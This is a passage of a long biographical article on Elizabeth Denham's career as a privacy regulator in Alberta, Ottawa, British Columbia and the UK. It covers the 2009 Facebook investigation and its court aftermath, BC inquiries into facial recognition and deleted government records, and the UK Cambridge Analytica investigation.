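# Elizabeth Denham: career from Canadian privacy offices to UK Information Commissioner

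## How did Denham become a privacy regulator, and what did the 2009 Facebook investigation achieve?

Elizabeth Denham is a Canadian archivist who became a privacy regulator and served as the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner from 2016 to 2021. Before that she was Director, Private Sector, at Alberta's privacy office (2003–2007), Assistant Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2007–2010) and Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia (2010–2016). Since leaving the UK post she has done advisory work, including some with a law firm, and taken a role at the data protection authority of Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel.

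A data protection authority is an independent public body that supervises how organisations use personal data, which is information about an identifiable person (Canadian law calls it personal information). These bodies have different enforcement powers. The UK regulator can impose fines. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada follows the ombudsman model, in which the office investigates and makes recommendations, and the Commissioner has to ask the Federal Court for an order if a company refuses to comply. The model still applied in 2026, when the Commissioner asked the court to make Google de-list certain search results after Google rejected the office's recommendations, as Global News reported in *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case*. Going to court is risky because the judge hears the matter afresh rather than just reviewing the Commissioner's report,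 and the Commissioner has to prove the case.

Denham came to privacy regulation through archival work. She studied history and then archival studies at the University of British Columbia, and became chief archivist for the City of Calgary. Archivists decide which records to keep, who may see them and when to destroy them, and privacy law involves most of the same questions. Denham worked on both when she took charge of preserving a hospital's patient records under a new health privacy law. She then ran a consultancy as the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, took effect.

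In 2003 Denham joined the Alberta office, shortly before the province's own private-sector privacy act took effect. Her post covered how businesses there handled customers' and employees' information. Alberta's Commissioner, unlike the federal one, can issue binding orders.

One investigation from the end of that period concerned TJX, the American owner of the Winners and HomeSense shops, after intruders took the details of at least 45 million payment cards from its systems. The Alberta and federal offices investigated together and reported in September 2007 that the company had collected too much information, kept it too long and relied on weak encryption. The information it collected included the driver's licence numbers of people who returned goods without a receipt. Denham's own role in the investigation is unclear. The complaint that a business was collecting more information than it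 needed came up again, on a far larger scale, in the 2009 Facebook investigation, which made her name.

### The complaint against Facebook

By the time that case reached its findings, Denham was Assistant Commissioner in Ottawa, where she also took part in talks with Google over Street View, its street-level photography service. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2009) credited her with leading the Facebook investigation, and the findings, including the legal analysis, went out under her name. Jennifer Stoddart, who headed the office as Privacy Commissioner, held the power to carry out the threat of going to the Federal Court.

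The complaint, dated 30 May 2008, came from the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Its students led the work. Denham's *Report of Findings into the Complaint* (2009) lists 24 allegations on 12 subjects, while CIPPIC counts 22. Facebook then had over 200 million users, nearly 12 million of them in Canada.

Denham's office sent both sides a preliminary report in March 2009 with 20 recommendations for Facebook, met the company twice, and published the final report on 16 July. The 12 subjects split evenly:

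- On four, including deception and the Facebook Mobile service, Denham found no breach.
- On four, including default privacy settings and advertising, she found a breach but accepted the fixes Facebook proposed.
- On the last four, she found a breach and Facebook had not agreed to put it right. These were third-party applications, account deactivation and deletion, the accounts of dead users, and information about people who had never joined.

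Facebook let users "hide" their date of birth, and the investigators at first assumed that this also stopped advertisers from using it. Then they found a user who had hidden hers and still received an advertisement aimed at people her age. Facebook explained that hiding a birthday only kept it from public display, but it had not told users this anywhere on the site.

Denham accepted that users had to put up with some advertising as a condition of using Facebook, because the site was free and the company needed revenue, but she wanted the advertising explained more plainly. She praised the site's detailed privacy controls and thanked the company for its cooperation. She was less patient when Facebook said it would have to consult its users before changing its documents, and replied that legal obligations do not depend on user approval.

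### How an application reached a user's friends

The serious part of the investigation concerned third-party applications. Since May 2007 Facebook had let outside developers build games, quizzes and horoscopes that users could add to their accounts. By mid-2009 there were over 350,000 active applications from more than 950,000 developers. The applications ran on the developers' own servers and drew on Facebook's database.

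When a user adds a quiz, she sees a screen stating that allowing access will let the quiz pull her profile information, photos, friends' information and any other content it "requires to work". If she agrees, Facebook gives the developer a key that lets the developer's server request nearly anything in her account except her contact details. The server can also request information about her friends, within their privacy settings, and in some cases about other members of a network she has joined.

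By default, those settings released a person's name, networks, friend list, education and work history, current city, relationship status, photos, groups and events. Religious views stayed private unless the user chose otherwise. The friend saw no screen. To keep her information from the quiz, she could either opt out of every application on the site, which meant using none herself, or block applications one at a time. Denham pointed out that to block them individually, the friend would have to guess which of 350,000 applications her own friends were likely to add.

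This raised problems of consent and safeguards under PIPEDA. Consent has to be meaningful, which requires that the person was given a clear explanation of what will happen to the information. Denham held that a screen asking users to agree to almost anything a developer might want gave them nothing specific to agree to, and she called consent obtained that way "meaningless". The friends had not given even that consent, and she did not think it appropriate to make them find out about the practice themselves and then opt out.

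Facebook relied on contracts to safeguard users' information. Its terms required developers to use information only for their application, to respect users' settings, and to delete most of what they received within 24 hours in some circumstances. Denham found no evidence that anything would physically stop a developer who ignored these terms. Developers could copy the information to their own machines, where Facebook could not track it. Facebook ran a programme to vet applications, but it was voluntary and cost the developer $375.

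Facebook "objected strenuously", in Denham's words. It said it was completely false to describe the access as seemingly unlimited and unmonitored, because it could trace every request to a key and a responsible account, and could remove bad applications. It also argued that developers would "play nice" because they had the most to lose from misbehaving. But tracing and removal happen after the developer already has the information.

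Two University of Virginia researchers surveyed the 150 most popular Facebook applications in 2007 and found that 8.7% needed no personal information and 82% needed only public details such as a name and friend list. Only the remaining 9.3% needed private information, though Facebook gave all 150 access to it. Facebook disputed the method and said the researchers had ignored its limits on how developers could use and keep the information they received.

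### What Facebook agreed to

Denham made four recommendations about applications, and in July Facebook in effect declined all of them. The office gave the company 30 days to reconsider. Facebook sent a counter-proposal on 17 August and announced a settlement on 27 August. The table compares her recommendations with Facebook's commitments, as recorded in its announcement and the regulator's later account.

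| Denham's recommendation, July 2009 | Facebook's commitment, August 2009 |
|---|---|
| Limit each application to the information it needs in order to run | Limit each application to the information it says it will access |
| Tell users each time what information an application requires, and why | Show a dialog box, with a link to the developer's own plain-language statement |
| Ask for express consent each time | Obtain express consent for each category of information |
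| Stop all disclosure of information about people who are not adding the application | Ask the person adding the application to approve access to friends' information, subject to the friends' settings |

The middle two rows are close to what she asked for, but the first and last are not. An application could still comply by declaring that it would collect a lot of data, and one person could still hand over another's information.

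Facebook (2009) presented the outcome as a success for everyone. The company said the Commissioner was satisfied with its commitments, and Elliot Schrage, its head of communications and public policy, said they "set a new standard for the industry". Facebook also promised to explain in its privacy policy the difference between deactivating and deleting an account, and why it collected dates of birth. It expected all the changes to take about 12 months because developers would have to rewrite their applications.

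The investigation still led to a real change. Before it, developers could by default receive almost everything about a user and her friends, and users did not learn what developers had received. Although the regulator had no power to fine and Canada had about 6% of Facebook's users, it got the company to rebuild the system that controlled this access. The new permissions screens arrived in 2010, the year Denham left for British Columbia.

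### The quiz app

In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, launched a personality quiz on Facebook called "thisisyourdigitallife". He paid many participants a small sum through online survey services. When they installed the quiz, Facebook asked for permission to disclose their information and their friends'. Facebook then gave Kogan the friends' names, genders, birthdates, profile pictures and "likes", and their current city if they had listed it, except for friends who had already turned off such sharing. Kogan used the data to build personality profiles. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, received data from the quiz and used it to target American voters with political messages.

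About 300,000 people installed the quiz, of whom only 272 were Canadian. Facebook estimated that the quiz may have received the data of more than 600,000 Canadians. That is about 2,200 for each Canadian installer, so most of the exposure presumably came through friends in other countries. Those 600,000 had not installed the quiz themselves, and even a perfectly clear consent screen would not have helped them, because it was shown to the friends who did.

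The fourth row of the table shows this gap. *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc. by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2019), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the British Columbia regulator, confirmed that the federal office had dropped its demand for a complete ban on sharing friends' information because of the commitments Facebook made in August 2009. The two offices still blamed Facebook. They concluded that the company would have avoided or significantly reduced the risk if it had carried out the recommendations and its own commitments in substance.

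That assessment seems too generous, and it comes partly from a regulator judging its own settlement. Facebook had promised to monitor developers, and there is strong evidence that it did so badly. It checked that an application's privacy policy link led to a working web page but did not read the policy. Better monitoring might well have caught Kogan. But the permissions system did roughly what Facebook had said it would do: when the person installing the quiz agreed to its request for access, the quiz received their friends' information. A ban would have stopped that transfer without anyone having to detect misuse.

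Facebook adopted much of Denham's original position in April 2014. New rules barred most applications from asking for friends' information, and a process called App Review made developers justify any request for more than basic information. Over the next four years, Facebook rejected 299,175 of 590,827 requests outright, or about half. The rejections suggest that the Virginia researchers and Denham had reason to think applications were getting more information than they needed, although the figures are an imperfect measure of what applications needed in 2009.

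Kogan applied under the new process in May 2014. Facebook refused within a day because the quiz did not need the information it was asking for. Yet existing applications had a year's grace to adapt, so the quiz went on collecting friends' information until May 2015. Facebook removed it only that December, after *The Guardian* reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of the data. (The UK regulator, by then under Denham, later fined Facebook over the affair.)

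### The case in the courts

Facebook disputed the 2019 findings and refused to implement the recommendations in a form the two offices would accept. The federal Commissioner, who had no power to issue orders, applied to the Federal Court in February 2020 and lost.

Justice Manson dismissed the application in 2023, finding an "evidentiary vacuum". The Commissioner had offered no testimony from users about what they understood, had called no expert on what Facebook could have done differently, and had not used the office's powers to compel evidence from the company. Manson also held that Facebook's duty to safeguard information ended once it disclosed the information to an application. If that were right, Denham's objection to relying on contracts would lose much of its legal force, because the misuse she worried about happened after disclosure.

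The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision in September 2024. Rennie (2024), in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous panel of three judges. Rennie disagreed with Manson mainly about what sort of question meaningful consent is, holding that it depends on what a reasonable person would have understood. That person is a legal construct, so a court does not need users to testify about their own state of mind. The court could work from the documents, which were about 4,500 words for the terms of service and 9,100 for the data policy. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told the US Senate that most people probably did not read them in full.

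Rennie also faulted Manson for not considering the friends separately, which Denham had done 15 years before. By signing up to Facebook, the friends had agreed to "an unknown disclosure, to an unknown app, at an unknown time". The people who installed the quiz had not given meaningful consent either, because a reasonable person would not have expected a personality quiz to harvest data for sale to a political consultancy. In one respect, Rennie went further than Denham. Denham had said in 2009 that once Facebook explained its practices clearly, it was up to users to read the explanation, but Rennie called the assumption that they read such policies "dubious".

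On safeguards, the appeal court found that Facebook had invited millions of applications onto its site and failed to supervise them adequately. Facebook pointed to about 6 million enforcement actions between 2012 and 2018, but did not disclose what they were for. By its own figures, 46% of developers had not looked at its policies since launching their applications. The company argued that reviewing every developer's privacy policy would be practically impossible, and that it was entitled to expect developers to honour their contracts.

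Facebook also argued that its practices had followed the Commissioner's own guidance and representations, going back to 2009. It raised the defences of estoppel and officially induced error, claiming in effect that the regulator had led it to believe it was complying. Manson did not need to decide the point. The office's acceptance of the permissions model makes the argument somewhat plausible, whatever its legal merits. The claim is also awkward for a regulator that had been pleased with the settlement.

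In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner welcoming the Federal Court of Appeal's decision* (2024), Philippe Dufresne, the current Commissioner, called the appeal ruling a "landmark". The ruling has had little practical effect so far. The appeal court suspended its own order in December 2024, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in June 2025 to hear Facebook's appeal, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*.

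The hearing took place on 19 March 2026. Swift (2026), in *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*, described about three hours of argument in which Facebook's lawyer was often on the defensive. CIPPIC, whose students had started the dispute with Facebook in 2008, returned as an intervener and argued that PIPEDA protects a right to privacy and does not merely balance it against commercial interests. CIPPIC (2026) thought members of the court seemed receptive, but as an intervener it was not a neutral observer. The court reserved its decision and appears not to have issued a judgment by early December 2026.

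The federal office, meanwhile, still settles with Facebook's parent company, Meta, by negotiation. In Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), published on 3 December, the company agreed to make reasonable efforts to address the office's concerns about how users recover hacked and disabled accounts. In return, the Commissioner paused the investigation, but can resume it if Meta does not meet its commitments and fails to fix the problem within 30 days of written notice.

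## What did Denham do as Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia?

British Columbia appointed Denham as Information and Privacy Commissioner in May 2010, and her six-year term ended on 6 July 2016. The Commissioner is an independent officer who answers to the legislature, not to the ministers whose departments she supervises. She oversees two laws. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) covers over 2,900 public bodies, including ministries, hospitals and city police forces. It gives the public a right to obtain government records and limits what those bodies may do with personal information. The Personal Information Protection Act covers more than 380,000 businesses, charities, unions and other private organisations.

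As British Columbia's commissioner, Denham could issue binding orders, whereas her office in Ottawa would have needed a court to compel Facebook. If mediation failed, she or an adjudicator acting for her held an inquiry and made an order, which the losing side could challenge in the province's Supreme Court. According to the *Annual Report 2015-16* (2016) of the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC), the office resolved more than 99% of that year's complaints without a formal hearing and issued 81 orders. Denham's best-known work was her investigation reports, in which she decided whether an organisation had broken the law. In these reports she could only recommend remedies, which took effect only if the organisation or the government accepted them.

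Denham wanted the office to look for problems before people complained about them. She created a policy and technology team to investigate whole systems and review new government projects for privacy risks, and she later added an audit programme. The work covered smart electricity meters, licence-plate recognition by Victoria police, and police record checks on job applicants. Complaints and enquiries still took up much of the office's time. OIPC counted 9,024 new files in 2015–16, about 50% more than in the year before she arrived, only nine of which were investigations it began itself. Two of the three investigations described below started with complaints before Denham widened their scope.

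### Searching every driver's face

On 15 June 2011 the Vancouver Canucks lost the final game of the Stanley Cup, and fans rioted downtown. Police collected thousands of photographs of people they could not name. The Insurance Corporation of British Columbia (ICBC), the publicly owned car insurer that also issues driving licences, offered to help identify them with its facial recognition software. Denham first monitored the offer, then opened a full investigation after complaints.

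Denham's *Investigation into the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2012) explains how ICBC's system worked. The software measured the shape of the face and the texture of the skin in each licence photograph, and converted these measurements into a string of ones and zeros called a template. When a driver renewed a licence, ICBC compared the new template with the driver's old one to confirm that they belonged to the same person. It also compared the new template with all 4.4 million others to see whether the same face appeared under another name. The software scored each possible match, and two investigators then examined the photographs separately, without knowing each other's decisions.

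ICBC had introduced the system in November 2008 to catch people who obtained licences under false names. In 2010 it bought an upgrade that could import outside photographs, because a police unit investigating car theft wanted to identify thieves filmed in bait cars. Police forces then sent ICBC 15 requests to name people in pictures. At least once, ICBC gave police a possible identity without a warrant.

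FIPPA allows a public body to use personal information for the purpose it was collected for and in a few other circumstances, including answering a lawful request for disclosure, which was the ground ICBC relied on. Denham agreed that ICBC could look up a named driver if police asked for that driver's address. But ICBC had to use every template it held to identify an unknown face, and she concluded that this changed "the purpose for the entire database". Only a subpoena, warrant or court order could authorise that, because a judge could then weigh the intrusion on millions of people against the public benefit.

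The premier's office had said from the start that ICBC's help was "subject to receipt of a court order", as The Georgia Straight reported in *ICBC offers facial-recognition technology to Vancouver police's riot investigation*. ICBC planned to run the search, tell police whether it had found a match, and require an order before releasing the name, but Denham required the order before the search.

Her distinction between looking up one record and using all of them is imperfect, because a computer searching for a name also has to go through other people's records. But a name search does not use their faces, and a face search can identify someone the searcher knows nothing about. Denham gave the example of a rogue employee who loads a photograph of an ex-spouse's new partner and gets back a home address.

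She found the anti-fraud use lawful and the security adequate, but ICBC had not told drivers that it was using facial recognition. She also found that an ICBC information officer had concluded in July 2010 that running searches for police was not authorised. ICBC's legal department disagreed, and the company could not produce a record of why it had set the assessment aside.

ICBC accepted all five recommendations, which included to stop searching without a court order and to give drivers clear notice. This had no effect on the riot investigation because Vancouver police had already turned the offer down, saying the technology "served no advantage", according to CTV News' *Court order needed to ID rioters with facial recognition tech*.

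### What organisations had to build

ICBC had a privacy manager, security policies and a committee to oversee them, but the committee had not met for months and there was no sign that anyone had consulted the manager before making the offer to police. Denham was trying to fix this kind of failure with "Getting Accountability Right with a Privacy Management Program", guidance she wrote with other Canadian regulators. In the guidance, accountability means that an organisation has working controls on its use of personal data and can prove it. OIPC's official biography, *Elizabeth Denham, Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, describes these programmes as building blocks that an organisation needs in place before it develops new systems.

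The checklist that Denham attached to the ICBC report gives a more concrete idea of what her office expected:

- a privacy officer on the executive team, with enough standing to influence decisions
- an inventory of the personal information the organisation holds, why it may hold it and how it protects it
- an assessment of privacy risks when a project is conceived, again when it is designed, and again when it is put into use
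- mandatory training, privacy terms in contracts, and a procedure for handling breaches
- regular audits and updates of all of this

A regulator can ask to see the programme without waiting for something to go wrong. But an organisation can document its programme well and still ignore it, as ICBC's executives had ignored their own officer's assessment. Progress was uneven. In 2015 Denham's auditors found gaps in how the province's health authorities handled privacy breaches. A few months later, she reported that the Ministry of Education could not find an unencrypted hard drive with the records of 3.4 million students.

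### The Mount Polley dam

Denham was also responsible for making government open its records. On 4 August 2014 a dam at the Mount Polley mine gave way and released 25 million cubic metres of water and mining waste into nearby lakes and a creek. Within days the BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association (FIPA), a campaign group, complained that the government had known of the danger and should have warned people.

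Section 25 of FIPPA requires a public body to disclose certain information "without delay", even if nobody has asked for it. The duty covers information about a risk of significant harm to health, safety or the environment, and any other information whose disclosure is "clearly in the public interest". It overrides every other part of the Act, including the exceptions that normally let governments keep records secret.

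For Denham's *Review of the Mount Polley Mine Tailings Pond Failure* (2015), her staff obtained five years of safety records from two ministries and checked them against what the mine's owner and its engineers had sent to government. Two events looked worrying. Inspectors had reported a crack in the outer bank in 2010, and heavy rain in May 2014 had brought the water to the top of the dam in places. A mining engineer advised that the crack was shallow and that the company had dealt with the high water quickly. A separate expert panel blamed the collapse on a design that had not properly accounted for the ground underneath, and said there had been no warning signs. Denham concluded that the government had not held information about a serious risk. She did not ask whether it should have, a harder question that probably mattered more to people living downstream.

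The Environmental Law Centre at the University of Victoria had made a different complaint, that the government was withholding information of public interest after the collapse. This complaint also failed under the office's existing approach. Two earlier commissioners had read "without delay" to mean that the duty applied only when disclosure was urgent, and by then the dam had failed and three official inquiries were under way.

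Denham decided that the existing approach was wrong. The ministries defended it, arguing that public bodies needed consistency and that a duty that overrides the whole Act should have a high threshold. FIPA replied that officials could wait until a matter was no longer urgent and then say nothing. Denham held that "without delay" governs how quickly a body must disclose, not whether it must. Under her new test, a body must disclose information when a disinterested and reasonable observer, knowing the information and all the circumstances, would find disclosure "plainly and obviously" in the public interest. In 2013 she had recommended that the legislature remove the urgency requirement, but she was able to remove it herself because her office, unlike a court, is not bound by its own past decisions.

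This reading of the text is persuasive, but its practical results were modest. Denham did not apply the new test to the ministries' past conduct, but asked them to review their Mount Polley records. She told the Williams Lake Tribune that "many records" met the threshold (*Commissioner's report on Mount Polley breach released*). The Ministry of Environment reviewed its records and decided that none did. Across the province, public bodies sent the office 20 public interest notifications in 2015–16, compared with 14 and 17 in the two previous years. The public body still makes the first decision about what to disclose, even though it may have something to hide.

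### Triple deleting

In May 2015 Tim Duncan, a former assistant to the transportation minister, wrote to Denham about a request for records on the Highway of Tears, a 720-kilometre stretch of road in northern British Columbia where many women have disappeared. Duncan said he had searched his email in November 2014 and found a dozen or more messages that seemed relevant. A colleague, George Gretes, told him to get rid of them, and when he hesitated, Gretes took his keyboard and deleted them.

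Denham's *Access Denied* (2015) describes what staff called a "triple delete". Deleting an email moved it to the Deleted Items folder. Emptying that folder moved it to a second one, Recover Deleted Items, where the user could recover it for up to 14 days. Emptying the second folder by hand removed the email for good, unless a backup had already copied it. Items in the second folder did not count towards the user's storage limit, so Denham saw no legitimate reason to empty it.

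While moving to a new email system, the government had forgotten to make the monthly backups that could have settled the matter, and at one point 48,000 mailboxes had none. Denham therefore had to decide largely on testimony. Gretes swore that he had never triple deleted anything, then admitted that he had triple deleted his own emails. Denham believed Duncan and found it more likely than not that Gretes had deleted the messages.

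Denham also examined how the ministry had answered the Highway of Tears request, and she extended the investigation to two requests made elsewhere in government. On the handling of all three, the evidence was stronger:

- The transportation ministry had found 36 pages in response to the Highway of Tears request, but told the applicant that it had no records. It reasoned that its meetings along the road had been about transport, not missing women.
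- In the Ministry of Advanced Education, the minister's chief of staff reported no emails to the minister. Investigators found about 20 in his account within minutes.
- In the premier's office, the official handling requests asked colleagues in person and kept track on a sticky note, which he threw away. The deputy chief of staff had not kept a single email she had sent from her government address.

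The deputy chief of staff said that nearly all her emails were "transitory", a category meant for spare copies and working drafts, which employees may destroy. Denham answered that this depends on what a record contains, and that an email giving advice on a decision does not become transitory just because it is an email. She made 11 recommendations, including a technical change to stop staff from emptying the recovery folder, compulsory training, and independent oversight of how government destroys records.

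Premier Christy Clark promised to act on Denham's recommendations. The government hired David Loukidelis to advise it on how to do so. He was one of the two former commissioners whose reading of section 25 Denham had just overturned. Loukidelis supported ending triple deletion but compared keeping every email to hoarding, as the Canadian Press reported in *B.C. Privacy Report Recommends Government Stop Triple Deleting Its Emails* (2015). Before Denham left, the government also replaced its 1936 law on document disposal with the Information Management Act.

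Denham referred Gretes to the police, the first time her office had done so. He pleaded guilty to misleading the Commissioner, and a judge fined him $2,500, half the maximum. The Times Colonist's *Ex-B.C. government employee pleads guilty in 'triple delete' case* reported that triple deleting was not prohibited at the time, and that police found no forensic evidence or witnesses to support Duncan's account. Gretes still denied deleting Duncan's emails. The conviction therefore proves that he lied about his own habits, but Denham's finding about Duncan's emails remains a judgement about which man to believe. Her office was less careful in its later annual report, which said without this qualification that it had uncovered "wilful destruction of records". FIPA, in *George Gretes charged after failing to tell truth* (2016), was disappointed that prosecutors could not charge anyone with obstructing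 the request itself.

### A duty to write things down

Denham wanted FIPPA to include a duty to document, which would require public bodies to record their key actions and decisions. She said that her office received numerous complaints each year about missing records of important decisions, and that the government often replied that it had never created any. She called this "oral government" and worried that her own recommendations would encourage it, since officials who could no longer delete emails might make phone calls instead.

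One objection is that officials need to speak frankly, and that a duty like this would create too much paperwork for them. Denham answered that the law could specify which decisions the duty covered, and that FIPPA already let governments withhold advice and recommendations. The duty would ensure that a record existed but would not determine who could read it. An all-party committee of the legislature agreed with her in 2016 and also recommended fines of up to $10,000 for destroying records to evade a request.

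The province adopted part of this. In 2017 it legislated a duty to document, which took effect in 2019, but put it in the Information Management Act rather than FIPPA. The duty applies to core government, not to all 2,900 public bodies, and the government's own chief records officer oversees it instead of the Commissioner, which falls well short of the independent oversight Denham had asked for. The province later made it an offence to destroy records to evade a request. *In the dark* recounts that FIPA found nothing published on whether anyone had enforced the new offence and had to file a freedom of information request to find out.

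## What did Denham do as UK Information Commissioner, and how was it judged?

British Columbia's commissioner could order organisations to change their practices but could not fine them. Denham told the podcast Serious Privacy in 2023 that the UK attracted her because its law had strong enforcement powers, which she called a "big stick". Her new office, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), supervised data protection and freedom of information. The law gave all of the ICO's powers to the Commissioner personally, so the office's decisions during her term were legally hers.

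The government named Denham as its preferred candidate in March 2016, and a House of Commons committee questioned her for over an hour on 27 April. When the committee asked whether she would work for the government or for Parliament, she answered "For Parliament and the people", according to PL&B's *Elizabeth Denham confirmed as the UK's next Information Commissioner*. She welcomed the much larger fines in a forthcoming EU law and thought company directors should sometimes be personally liable for data breaches.

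Denham planned to use fines last. In *Denham approved as next UK Information Commissioner*, Bracy quoted her plan to educate organisations, share good practice and audit them before moving on to "companies with a bad attitude". She expected most of the trouble to come from small, shady firms, because big companies had a brand to protect. She was partly right, since nuisance calls and texts took up much of her time, but her most disputed cases involved Facebook, British Airways and Marriott.

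The committee approved her the same day. She took office on 18 July 2016 for a five-year term but stayed until 30 November 2021.

At first, Denham could fine anyone up to £500,000. The largest penalty in her office's first annual report after she arrived was £400,000, against the telecoms firm TalkTalk, according to Professional Security. On 25 May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept after Brexit, raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A new UK Data Protection Act also let her audit private companies without their consent. The old limit still applied to breaches that had ended before 25 May 2018, including the one in her best-known case.

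The ICO's staff also grew. *Information Commissioner* (James, 2018), a minister's written answer to Parliament, put the number at 392 in March 2015. Insurance Age obtained the ICO's own figures through a freedom of information request, and its article *ICO boosts data protection staff ahead of GDPR* (2018) reported 442 staff in 2016 and 537 in March 2018. Denham recalled in 2023 that staff numbers had tripled by the time she left. Tripling the 2016 figure would give about 1,300 people, which is probably too high.

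### The political data investigation

In May 2017 Denham opened an investigation into how political campaigns used personal data, after allegations that they had secretly profiled voters during the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. The investigation became world news in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on users and their friends from Aleksandr Kogan's Facebook quiz.

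Denham had already asked Cambridge Analytica for access to its records, and the company had missed her deadline. She could not enter its offices without a warrant, and said on television that she was applying for one. Consultants working for Facebook entered first, but left when the ICO asked them to. A High Court judge granted the warrant on 23 March, and her officers searched the London premises that night. Critics complained that the company had been left with days to destroy evidence. Parliament, which was then debating the new Data Protection Act, added a power to demand information within 24 hours and an offence of destroying information to keep it from the regulator.

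In July 2018 Denham announced that she intended to fine Facebook £500,000 for a "lack of transparency and security issues", as wired-gov's *ICO reports on data in political campaigning* (2018) recorded. She imposed the fine in October, finding that Facebook had given developers access to people's information without sufficiently clear consent and had not properly checked how they used it. Facebook objected that there was no evidence Kogan had passed British users' data to Cambridge Analytica. Denham replied that even if this was true, Facebook had exposed those users to a serious risk. She said the fine would have been much higher under the GDPR.

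Facebook appealed, alleging bias and unfair procedure. In June 2019 the tribunal ordered the ICO to disclose documents about how it had reached its decision, and the ICO challenged that order. The two sides settled in October. Facebook paid the full £500,000 without admitting liability and could keep documents the ICO had disclosed. Because they settled, no British court ruled on Denham's findings, whereas the Canadian regulator's later case against Facebook reached the Supreme Court of Canada.

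The only criminal conviction was for disobeying an enforcement notice, not for misusing Facebook data or interfering in an election. David Carroll, an American academic, had asked Cambridge Analytica's affiliate, SCL Elections, for the data it held about him. SCL gave him an incomplete answer and argued that an American had no right to more under UK law. In May 2018 Denham served a notice ordering it to comply. SCL did not, so she prosecuted it, and it pleaded guilty in January 2019. Denham later gave the fine as £18,000, although the ICO had announced £15,000 plus costs at the time.

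ICO (2020) reported the final results in a letter to Parliament that Denham signed on 2 October. Her staff had examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. They found that Cambridge Analytica and SCL had bought large amounts of commercial data about American voters, combined it with Kogan's data on about 30 million of them, and used machine learning to predict their personalities and political views. The software the companies used was mostly free and widely available. SCL's advertised "5,000 data points" on each American adult seemed exaggerated, and some of its own employees doubted the predictions.

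Denham concluded that the two companies had not been involved in the referendum "beyond some initial enquiries" about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). The data Kogan gave them could not have been used, because it concerned American voters. An annex to the letter is a little less categorical and says that Cambridge Analytica appeared to have done limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU, analysing UKIP's membership data.

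Because possible access to the data from Russia was outside her remit, Denham referred reports of it to the National Crime Agency. Her staff then found no additional evidence of Russian involvement on the servers they had obtained. She did not rule on whether Russia had interfered in the referendum.

### Did the findings fall short?

Many people had expected more. In the preface to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), Denham had described countries "struggling to retain fundamental democratic principles" in the face of opaque digital techniques. Two years later, she described Cambridge Analytica as a company with ordinary tools, poor security and boastful marketing. Decision Marketing's *UK data giants 'off the hook' over Cambridge Analytica* reported that the ICO had dropped a promised final report, which led to claims that the office was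 burying the subject.

Denham replied that her office had followed the evidence, acted where it found breaches and said so openly where it did not. The letter to Parliament served as the final account. Her office had also fined Vote Leave £40,000, Leave.EU £15,000 and Emma's Diary, a parenting club, £140,000, and had audited the main political parties. Denham (2020) argued in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation* that the work "drew back the curtain" on practices that affected many people but that few knew about.

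Much of the disappointment came from the language used in 2018. Denham was doing her job when she reported that she had not found what people expected, and the finding about Kogan's data is well reasoned. The investigation was also limited because some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted and several senior figures refused interviews. The ICO could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, had been used in a particular campaign.

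In October 2020, after the inquiry into data brokers, Denham ordered the credit reference agency Experian to change how it used people's data for marketing. A tribunal overturned most of that order in 2023, and the ICO lost its appeal the following year.

### Hospital records and automated decisions

In July 2017 Denham ruled on an agreement between the Royal Free hospital trust in London and DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The app relied on a standard NHS formula rather than machine learning.

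Denham found that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not have expected this use of their records, the trust had not told them enough about it, and it had not shown that testing an app required so many. She held the trust responsible because it controlled the data, and made no finding against DeepMind. The trust signed an undertaking to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials
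- explain how future trials would respect patients' confidentiality
- complete a privacy impact assessment
- commission an independent audit of the trial and give her the results

She did not fine the trust or make it stop using Streams. The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, concluded in 2018 that the trust's current use of the app was lawful. She had described this approach to Parliament. It fixed the paperwork without interrupting a tool that doctors found useful, but the trust faced no penalty for unlawfully sharing 1.6 million people's records.

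When software helps decide who gets a loan or a job, the person affected may not be able to find out the reasons for the decision. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. Denham gave a speech on privacy, transparency and the new law in March 2018 at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Her office and the institute then wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in May 2020.

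The guidance describes six things an organisation may need to explain: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation did about fairness, about safety and accuracy, and about the effects on people. A rejected job applicant might care most about the reasons and about fairness, while a patient might care more about accuracy. Under the guidance, organisations should use a model that people cannot readily interpret only after considering the risks, and should then use additional tools to help explain its results. The guidance is not legally binding, so an organisation that ignores it faces legal consequences only if it also breaks the underlying law.

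### Facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. Denham had objected in British Columbia to searching every driver's photograph to find a few rioters, and she took a similar view of the cameras. In October 2019 she published a formal opinion on their use by police. It stated that:

- data protection law applies to every face the system scans, even if it deletes the data within seconds
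- a force must show that each use is strictly necessary and proportionate
- it must assess the privacy risks beforehand and have a written policy

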